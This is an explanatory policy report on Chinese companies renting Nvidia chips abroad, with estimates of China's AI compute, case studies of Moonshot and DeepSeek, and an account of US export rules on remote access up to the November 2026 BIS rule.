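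Erich Grunewald left rented chips out of his forecast of the compute that China would acquire in 2026 because the companies renting them don't own them. He expected Chinese companies to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents (roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents), with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300-equivalents. About 60% of the total would be Nvidia H200s imported with US permission, and a quarter would be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries. He noted that the largest cluster ByteDance rents from Oracle might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, nearly four-fifths of the total he expected Chinese companies to acquire that year.

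The H200s are the least certain part of that forecast. When Zakaria made his count, the regulatory status of Chinese orders for them was unresolved, and King reports that US licences capped each customer at 75,000 chips. If few arrived, rented chips would have made up an even larger share of China's new compute in 2026.

### How renting changes the total

The table combines these estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. The first two rows use Epoch AI's figures for what China has and King's minimum estimate for what it rents. The other three use Zakaria's count, with his low, middle and high figures for rented chips.

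| Chips counted as China's own | China's own | Rented | Total | Increase from renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully owned only | 1.05 | 0.67 | 1.72 | 64% |
| Lawfully owned and smuggled | 1.71 | 0.67 | 2.38 | 39% |
| Lawfully owned and smuggled | 1.82 | 0.60 | 2.42 | 33% |
| Lawfully owned and smuggled | 1.82 | 1.03 | 2.84 | 56% |
| Lawfully owned and smuggled | 1.82 | 1.80 | 3.62 | 99% |

Renting therefore increases China's compute by somewhere between a third and 100%, depending mostly on how many rentals have gone unreported. On Zakaria's middle figures, rented chips provide 36% of the compute that Chinese companies can use, more than any other source. They also help raise China's share of the world's AI compute from about 5% to about 14%. That is still a small share for a whole country. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about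 as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

Zakaria calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", although his highest estimate for smuggled chips is seven times his lowest, and his highest for rented chips only three times. Both ranges depend on guesses about what nobody has seen, but the guess about smuggling is easier to check. Prosecutors who catch a smuggler often uncover earlier shipments too, whereas a lawful rental gives them nothing to investigate. The cloud companies know who their customers are, but when ChinaTalk asked the four big American ones how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would answer. Zakaria thinks the smaller neoclouds are the least understood.

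The rented total can also change much faster than the others. By signing a lease, a company can add tens of thousands of chips to China's total without any of them entering China, and it can lose them just as quickly. King's and Zakaria's estimates, both published in the first half of 2026, may now be too low, because the Johor campus has since doubled in size and the press has reported Tencent's lease of about 100,000 Oracle chips. The US rule of November 2026 could bring the total back down.

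### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates China's compute from how much its AI services need. Nick Corvino made the estimate without seeing Zakaria's result. He estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He assumed that chips serving users are busy only about 55% of the time, so the companies need 431,000 installed. Adding 128,000 for training brought the minimum to about 558,000. He then assumed that this was only a fifth of China's chips, because many others are in transit, newly installed or held in reserve. That gives a total of 2.8 million.

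Zakaria had also arrived at 2.8 million, and ChinaTalk took the agreement as a sign that both estimates might be right. The agreement is weak evidence, because Corvino's last step multiplies his minimum of 558,000 chips by five, on the assumption that 20% of chips are active. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. His minimum is also less than half the number of chips China lawfully owns by Zakaria's count, so the workloads he listed could in theory run without any rented or smuggled chips.

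His figure for training is more useful here. He started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised that by half, because he suspects Chinese laboratories understate their compute. He then estimated how many runs of various sizes the country's developers carry out, including failed experiments, and calculated a total of about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters are active for four months a year, that requires 128,000 H100-equivalents.

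An eighth of the chips that Zakaria thinks China rents would be enough for all of that. So either most of the rented chips are used for something other than training, or training now needs far more compute than Corvino assumed. Both are probably true to some extent. Developers have moved on to larger models than V3.

Zakaria doubts that rented chips are much use for large-scale training, because signals are delayed over long distances. He is almost certainly wrong, because distance from China barely slows a training run that stays at one foreign site. A reader of his article made the same objection and suggested that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

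### Moonshot's chips

National totals can't show what would happen to a developer that lost its rented chips. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, is the best available test because it has reportedly used or sought chips in China and several other countries.

The most serious claim came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely" to train its models. He said this broke US export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The charge applies more clearly to the acquired servers than to the chips in Thailand, since remote access generally needed no licence at the time. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell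 chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a similar account of the US government's position, that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

If Kratsios is right, Moonshot used offshore chips for at least some of its training. It remains unclear how many it used, or whether K3's main training run took place in Thailand, in China or partly in each.

Chips do not fully explain K3's quality. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. A developer that does this gets some of the benefit of another company's compute without renting any of its chips. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) gives more credit to Moonshot's engineers, tracing the model to months of work on architecture and training methods that its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had described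 at an Nvidia conference in March.

Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after the launch because it did not have enough inference compute to serve them. The company was already planning a much larger successor, and Chen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that it was looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips to build it.

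By early November Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe. Hess (2026) reported its approaches to cloud providers in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, ten days before the US rule came out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. This complicates the usual picture, in which Chinese companies train abroad and serve their users from home. A company with many foreign customers has good reason to rent chips near them, and China's rules on its own citizens' data don't prevent it.

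The evidence of banned chips inside China is more doubtful. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers, seen by Bloomberg, for a deal signed in August 2026. The papers cover 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin used a bank loan to buy them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and pledged its contract with Moonshot as security.

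Moonshot disputes the papers, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Supermicro said they did not do business with the companies involved. Lingmeixin could have exaggerated its contract to get the loan, or Moonshot could have good reasons to deny a real one. The public evidence doesn't show which is true.

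Even if the papers are genuine, the deal is tiny. At eight chips per server, the 32 servers hold 256 chips, too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. The contract was worth $64.8 million, or about $253,000 per chip, three times what Tencent agreed to pay per chip in Japan. If Moonshot agreed to that price, it must have wanted chips on Chinese soil very badly.

Moonshot abandoned a larger deal in Indonesia, worth $150 million. It was for Blackwells, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At Tencent's Japanese price, that would pay for about 1,900 chips, a smaller cluster than INF Tech's. Moonshot could hardly have relied on it for a much larger K4, so it probably had other supplies or was looking for them.

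The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to offshore chips. This forecast is the clearest sign of how much Moonshot needs those chips. It implies that the current gap is about six months. If compute alone determined the pace, the doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its development compute from abroad. This inference is rough because Moonshot could also respond by training smaller models or buying more chips at home. Moonshot apparently expects a serious delay, but it doesn't expect to stop releasing models.

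### DeepSeek and the domestic alternative

DeepSeek is the main example of a Chinese developer that depends less on chips rented abroad. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is large-scale inference without Nvidia chips. DeepSeek is also building up its own sites. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found it advertising for data center staff in Inner Mongolia. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which are Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

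Wu and colleagues studied six leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. Their best guess is that these companies often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely for the first stage of training large models, called pre-training. The clearest exception they found was an image model that Z.ai trained entirely on domestic chips. It has 16 billion weights, which probably makes it 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models. Moonshot was advertising jobs both for buying cloud capacity and for building data centers. It didn't mention foreign clouds in the advertisements, but a company has little reason to do so when recruiting engineers in Beijing.

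Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. If true, this would be stronger evidence of independence, because it would show that a Chinese company can train a very large model at home, though not that doing so is cheap or quick. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible, alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comparing Huawei's systems with Nvidia's. If Meituan's chips were about as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B or 910C, the cluster would equal between 17,000 and 38,000 H100s. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already handle inference for popular models and are beginning to power training.

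Developers still have practical reasons to prefer Nvidia for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Bugs are more disruptive in training than in running a chatbot, because a bug that would only slow down one answer can halt a training run on thousands of chips for hours.

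Supply is the other limit. Chinese chipmakers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, against Nvidia's 55%, according to the IDC figures in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, but that market is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

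New data centers in China can't make up for a lack of chips to put in them. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will add 60,000 H100-equivalents between late 2026 and early 2028, while the Johor campus added five times as many in nine months.

### How much training happens abroad

Nobody has published a measured share, but the estimates above allow a rough calculation if we assume that large-scale pre-training takes place only on Nvidia's stronger chips. These include the A100s, A800s and H800s that companies bought lawfully and hold in China, equivalent to 217,000 H100s, as well as the chips smuggled into China and those rented abroad. About 43% of this training-grade compute is abroad if we use King's minimum for rentals and Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, or 61% if we use Zakaria's middle figures for both.

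Chips rented abroad could account for a larger share of the work than of the chips, because smuggled chips often reach China in lots too small for a big training run. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Nvidia also doesn't service smuggled clusters, whereas a rented site in Malaysia or Japan comes with thousands of new chips already connected and a supplier who will repair them. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases suggest that some smuggling is much larger in scale, and some buyers may have big clusters that outsiders don't know about.

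Roughly half of China's large-scale pre-training probably takes place abroad, although anything from a third to three-quarters would fit the evidence. The share must vary widely between companies. It is probably above half for Alibaba and ByteDance if, as Tan believes, they rely on chips in Southeast Asia for their best models. Nothing public suggests that it is large for DeepSeek.

The share of inference done abroad is probably well under half. China's data rules keep much of the work in the country, where Huawei's chips and the 1.5 million H20s can do it. The main exception is service to foreign customers. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of chatbots and video tools, earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to Wu and colleagues, while Z.ai earned less than 10%.

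## Why could Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, and what changed in 2026?

Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy because US export law regulated where chips went and who received them, but not who used them over a network. A Chinese company needed a US licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip anywhere in the world, and the government's policy was to refuse one. The same company could rent the chip from its owner in Norway or Malaysia without a licence. Since 19 November 2026, all but small rentals have needed a US licence too.

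### Why a rental was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting commercial items, including many with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The regulations cover the movement of "items", which can be goods, software or technical knowledge, but not services. Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and giving it a new user or a new use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer.

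In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking how these rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of any results a foreign customer took home. By the same reasoning, a data center owner would not be the exporter when a Chinese tenant downloaded the weights of a model it had trained there.

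The opinion had exceptions, and Treasury sanctions applied separately, but neither affected an ordinary company training a chatbot. A provider that sent customers controlled software or non-public technical instructions was still exporting them. Americans could not knowingly supply computing that would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

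BIS based its answer on the facts in the letter and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. In the letter, customers ran programs on shared pools of machines, and the provider could not see what they were running. Nscale's single-tenant cluster in Norway is very different from this arrangement, but the main argument still applies because the tenant never receives a chip.

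The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It found that an online store does not export software when customers use a program on the store's server instead of downloading it, because they send in data and get processed data back. BIS repeated the 2009 conclusion without re-examining it.

*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export. It also points out that BIS never meant the opinions as a complete set of rules for the cloud. They answered particular questions, but companies had little other guidance for well over a decade.

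### From the chip's destination to the buyer's parent

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Whether a seller needed a licence depended on the chip's destination. The requirement applied even to chips made in Taiwan, because the "foreign direct product rule" extends US controls to foreign goods made with certain American technology or software. The same rule gives the United States legal authority over an Nvidia chip that a British company owns in Norway.

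Under the 2022 controls, a Chinese company could still have a foreign subsidiary buy advanced chips and install them in a data center outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on 17 November 2023 by adding a headquarters test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement also covered any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, was headquartered there. BIS would refuse these licences by default.

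The 2023 rule also extended the location test to more countries, but not to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. A company from almost anywhere except China could still buy advanced chips for data centers in those four countries without a licence.

BIS wrote the headquarters test to stop companies from undermining the controls by setting up servers abroad where Chinese companies could keep training their models, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The test only partly achieved this, because it applied to whoever received the chips. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could not buy a server full of B200s, but Nscale could buy one and rent it to the subsidiary, because the 2009 opinion left the rental outside the rules.

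BIS knew about this gap. In the same 2023 document, it asked the public what further rules it should write for cloud providers whose customers were developing large AI models, and how providers could identify those customers. It also asked about a hardware solution, in which manufacturers would sell chips in sets of up to 256 that could send data outside the set at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. Buyers could run small and medium-sized jobs on one set, but they could not easily join many sets for a very large training run. BIS did not require a licence for remote access until 2026.

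### The AI Diffusion Rule limited where chips could go

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists the rule's other main parts, including a new control on the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies mostly had until 15 May to comply.

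The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Norway and Japan, faced few limits. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were almost completely shut out. Each remaining country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

Total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's power, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A total of 790 million TPP for a whole country is therefore equal to about 50,000 H100s.

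That was a tight limit for Malaysia, where the Johor campus alone later had more than 11 times that much computing power. Malaysia could have exceeded its allocation, because chips installed by cloud companies that passed a US security review did not count toward it. Still, the allocation used the location test, and it would have affected Chinese tenants only by leaving fewer chips in Malaysia for them to rent. It would not have restricted ByteDance's rental in Norway or Tencent's in Japan.

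The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would later rescind and replace it. As Crowell & Moring (2026) explain, the rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test for the strongest chips into another section of the regulations, where it became part of the worldwide licence requirement. BIS was not enforcing that requirement but had not amended the regulations, so exporters could not be sure whether it still enforced the headquarters test for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

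A year later, on 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a "rule" and so could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought this would make little practical difference, because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

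BIS kept one threat against cloud providers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List, even if it had broken no export rule, for training models for Chinese-headquartered customers that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia could therefore lose its chip supply over a lawful rental, but only if its customer was training such models.

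### Three attempts to fix the law in early 2026

On 15 January 2026, BIS published a rule that made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to customers in China. BIS would now decide licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. Applicants had to certify that the chips were below a performance limit and that selling them to China would not delay orders from American customers. The buyer also had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

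The notice in the Federal Register (2026), however, kept the presumption of refusal for exports to Chinese companies outside China. Alibaba therefore had some chance of buying H200s for a data center in Hangzhou but almost none of buying them for its own site in Malaysia. BIS was combining the two tests in a way that gave Chinese buyers better terms at home than abroad.

Congress was working on a more direct solution. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item through a network connection if the Commerce Secretary decided that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April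 2025. Latham & Watkins report that it was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee as of 20 March 2026.

The Act would give BIS a power but leave it to choose which items, customers and uses needed a licence. BIS could go well beyond AI chips, and could also regulate remote use of chips inside the United States. The Senate's version is more specific, mentioning the training of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that would undermine human rights. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, argues that the Senate bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

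The Act's supporters described the existing law much as the cloud companies did. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for training AI models by remote access. BIS required licences for such rentals later that year, and anyone challenging that requirement in court could cite his statement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then cleared up the confusion about subsidiaries. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever that company was. BIS's decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule applied only to other customers. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License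 Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips.

The guidance did not ban rentals. It said that "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance "until further notice", but BIS did not define the term. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) interprets this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a required licence. An operator with Chinese tenants could keep working for now, but had no assurance that BIS would let it continue.

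### The November rule has two separate licences

The new rule appeared on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies even while the public can comment on it, which they can do until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

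The rule creates one licence for data centers with Chinese customers and another for chips going to five countries. The two licences have different triggers and exemptions, but they are easy to confuse because both affect data centers in Southeast Asia.

| | Data center licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Supplying chips for a data center that gives over 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau | Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
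| Main concern | Remote use by Chinese companies | Diversion |
| Test | Headquarters of the data center's customer | Location of the chip, then headquarters of the buyer |
| Minimum size | Over 12 million TPP | None |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, subject to reporting |

An American cloud company such as Oracle can send chips to its own data centers in Malaysia without a five-country licence, but it needs a data center licence if it rents a large number of them to Tencent.

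### How the data center licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for the chips rather than treating the rental of computing power as an export. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center supplying a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

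The chip seller therefore has to find out who the data center's customers will be. Sellers, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In 2009 BIS told cloud providers that they did not need to ask about nationality. Now a provider with a customer like Spring, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, has to find out who owns or controls that customer.

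A company cannot avoid the licence by buying chips for European customers and signing up a Chinese one after delivery. If a data center later begins supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. This applies even if the servers stay where they are, because a new use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers.

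The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Data centers are linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this rule, an operator could stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings.

A large cloud company may have trouble with this definition because it often runs its sites as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A small neocloud could keep each of several unconnected sites just below the limit and rent out the chips there. A developer could use those chips to run a chatbot or many small experiments, but could not easily use them for one large training run.

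Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which for a neocloud could mean losing access to Nvidia's next chips. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said that it will presume refusal. The deadline also applies to Nscale's ByteDance rental and Tencent's much larger Oracle lease, if the tenants have begun using the chips.

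Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next, need no data center licence. BIS exempted them because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Alibaba, which runs online shops. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models, so a provider relying on the exemption would need some way of knowing what its customer was doing. The provider described in the 2008 letter could not see its customers' programs.

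### How the five-country licence works

The other licence applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. For example, a Malaysian company that wants a single rack of advanced Nvidia chips for Malaysian hospitals needs this licence. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up with a forbidden buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

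This is mainly a location test, like the Diffusion Rule's national allocations, but without a fixed quantity for each country. The exemption adds a headquarters test. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence as long as the seller reports on the shipments, monthly according to Stan. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local and European rivals in Southeast Asia. Nscale, for example, needs a licence to send new chips to Indonesia because it is British, while Oracle does not.

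BIS also restored the older licence requirements for countries on its lists of concern. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and removed the rule's control on model weights. A Chinese company that has lawfully trained a model in Malaysia can therefore still copy the weights to China without the licence that the rule would have required.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

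Twelve million TPP is not much by the standards of AI companies. It equals about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,800 each. A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 and lowers the limit to 333 chips. With eight chips to a server, a data center could give its Chinese customers 94 servers of H100s or 41 of B200s before it needed a licence.

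The table compares the threshold with the rentals described most fully in public. The last column lists the licences each provider would need to install new chips for the same customer.

| Tenant and provider | Host country | Chips | Total TPP | Times the threshold | Licences for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200 | 83 million | 7 | Data center |
| INF Tech, Indosat | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | 83 million, if B200s | 7 | Both |
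| Tencent, Nscale (planned) | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | At least 216 million | At least 18 | Both |
| Tencent, Datasection | Japan | 15,000 B200 | 540 million | 45 | Data center |
| Tencent, Oracle | Several in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, model not public | 500 million to 3.6 billion | 42 to 300 | Data center |

The figure for the GB300s is a minimum because it counts each one as a single B200. Oracle's range runs from 100,000 A100s to 100,000 B200s. Oracle's chips are spread over several data centers, but even if 100,000 A100s were split evenly among ten unlinked sites, the 10,000 at each site would total about 50 million TPP, which is over the limit.

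All of these rentals are far above the threshold, so lowering it would not cover any more of them. Raising it to 100 million TPP would exempt ByteDance's and INF Tech's rentals but none of Tencent's. The exact threshold matters more to smaller customers, such as universities and start-ups that rent a few dozen servers. It also matters whether BIS counts customers separately or together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power for Chinese "companies", in the plural, so a careful operator would add up the computing power of all its Chinese customers.

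A company could still do serious work below the limit. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 760 H100s could train a similar model in about five months. That is slow but feasible, and more efficient methods would shorten the training time. But a leading model of late 2026 would need far more computing power.

Splitting rentals into small pieces would not preserve the rental business as a whole. At 760 chips per site, Chinese companies would need almost 900 unlinked data centers to keep even King's minimum of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents without licences.

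### What remains of the 2009 opinion

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its earlier position but not overturned it. Supplying computing power is still not an export in itself. Providers can serve Chinese customers below the threshold without a data center licence, and can serve customers from most other countries in any quantity.

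The rule also seems not to cover chips in the United States. BIS requires the data center licence for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a chip from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia is none of these. On this reading, a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia without a licence, although it could not rent the same cluster in Norway. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap, because the Act covers access by a foreign person as well as the movement of chips.

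The law firm Morrison Foerster objects that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes significant but contestable claims about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule. BIS calls the data center licence a "logical extension" of existing controls, under which companies already needed a licence to export chips "for" entities headquartered in China. Much could depend on what "for" means. If it covers chips that a neocloud bought to serve one Chinese tenant, the neocloud may have needed a licence even before the rule. Nscale's purchase of chips to serve Spring would be an obvious case to examine.

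The stronger evidence supports the providers' position. Under the 2009 opinion, the rules did not cover supplying computing power, and Wiley's lawyers say US export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before November 2026. In 2023, after introducing the headquarters test, BIS asked the public what additional rules it might need for cloud providers. It probably would not have asked if it thought the test already covered their Chinese tenants. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act also wanted new legislation because they believed BIS lacked the authority to control remote access.

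A provider could still have broken the law if it was only a front for a Chinese customer that really owned the chips, because the headquarters test has applied to such purchases since 2023. If the rental was genuine, the risk of punishment for past conduct seems low. But providers applying for a licence by February 2027 must tell BIS about the tenants whose earlier access it may consider unlawful.

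## Is it better for the United States to cut off rented chips or to keep renting them out?

The United States has not fully chosen between cutting off Chinese tenants and renting to them, because BIS has yet to decide which of them may keep their rented chips after 17 February 2027. The case for cutting them off is strongest for training, because the developer can take the finished model home and keep it. Inference is the strongest case for renting, since a developer that answers its users from rented chips needs them every day.

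### The case for cutting off

A developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. Tan calls it logically inconsistent to restrict chip sales while letting people use the chips remotely. The US government now takes the same view. The November rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls.

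When a lease ends, the supplier gets its chips back, but the customer can keep the models it trained on them. If Alibaba trains a model in Malaysia and copies the weights to China, ending the lease afterwards does not take that model away.

According to Tan, supporters of a cut-off also fear that Chinese companies will use American computing power to match the best American models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and then take American companies' customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's strength in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. A ban on Chinese tenants would only partly solve that problem, because when a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot does, an American or European company can run the model on its own chips.

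The case for cutting off rented chips depends much more on what China would lose than on what anyone else would gain. A cutoff would free the chips for other users, but American laboratories would gain little even if they got all of them, since King's minimum of 670,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's total. Chinese companies would lose at least 28% of the compute they can use, even counting smuggled chips.

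### The case for renting

The best-known argument for renting is that it gives the United States a lot of leverage over developers that rely on foreign clouds. Erich Grunewald, who forecast China's compute for 2026, thinks Washington could deny Chinese customers most of the world's rentable compute, at least for large-scale use. He was less sure that it could get providers in other countries to check their customers properly. He was explaining why chip ownership matters, and he did not argue that Chinese companies should be free to rent chips without limit.

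Tan writes that a government acting on this idea could leave the rentals alone while they seem tolerable and end them quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening. He thinks it could cut them off only once, so acting early would give up future leverage for a small immediate gain. He suspects that the Biden and Trump administrations left the gap open partly for this reason. But he expects the United States to need some restriction eventually if it keeps trying to limit China's access to the best AI.

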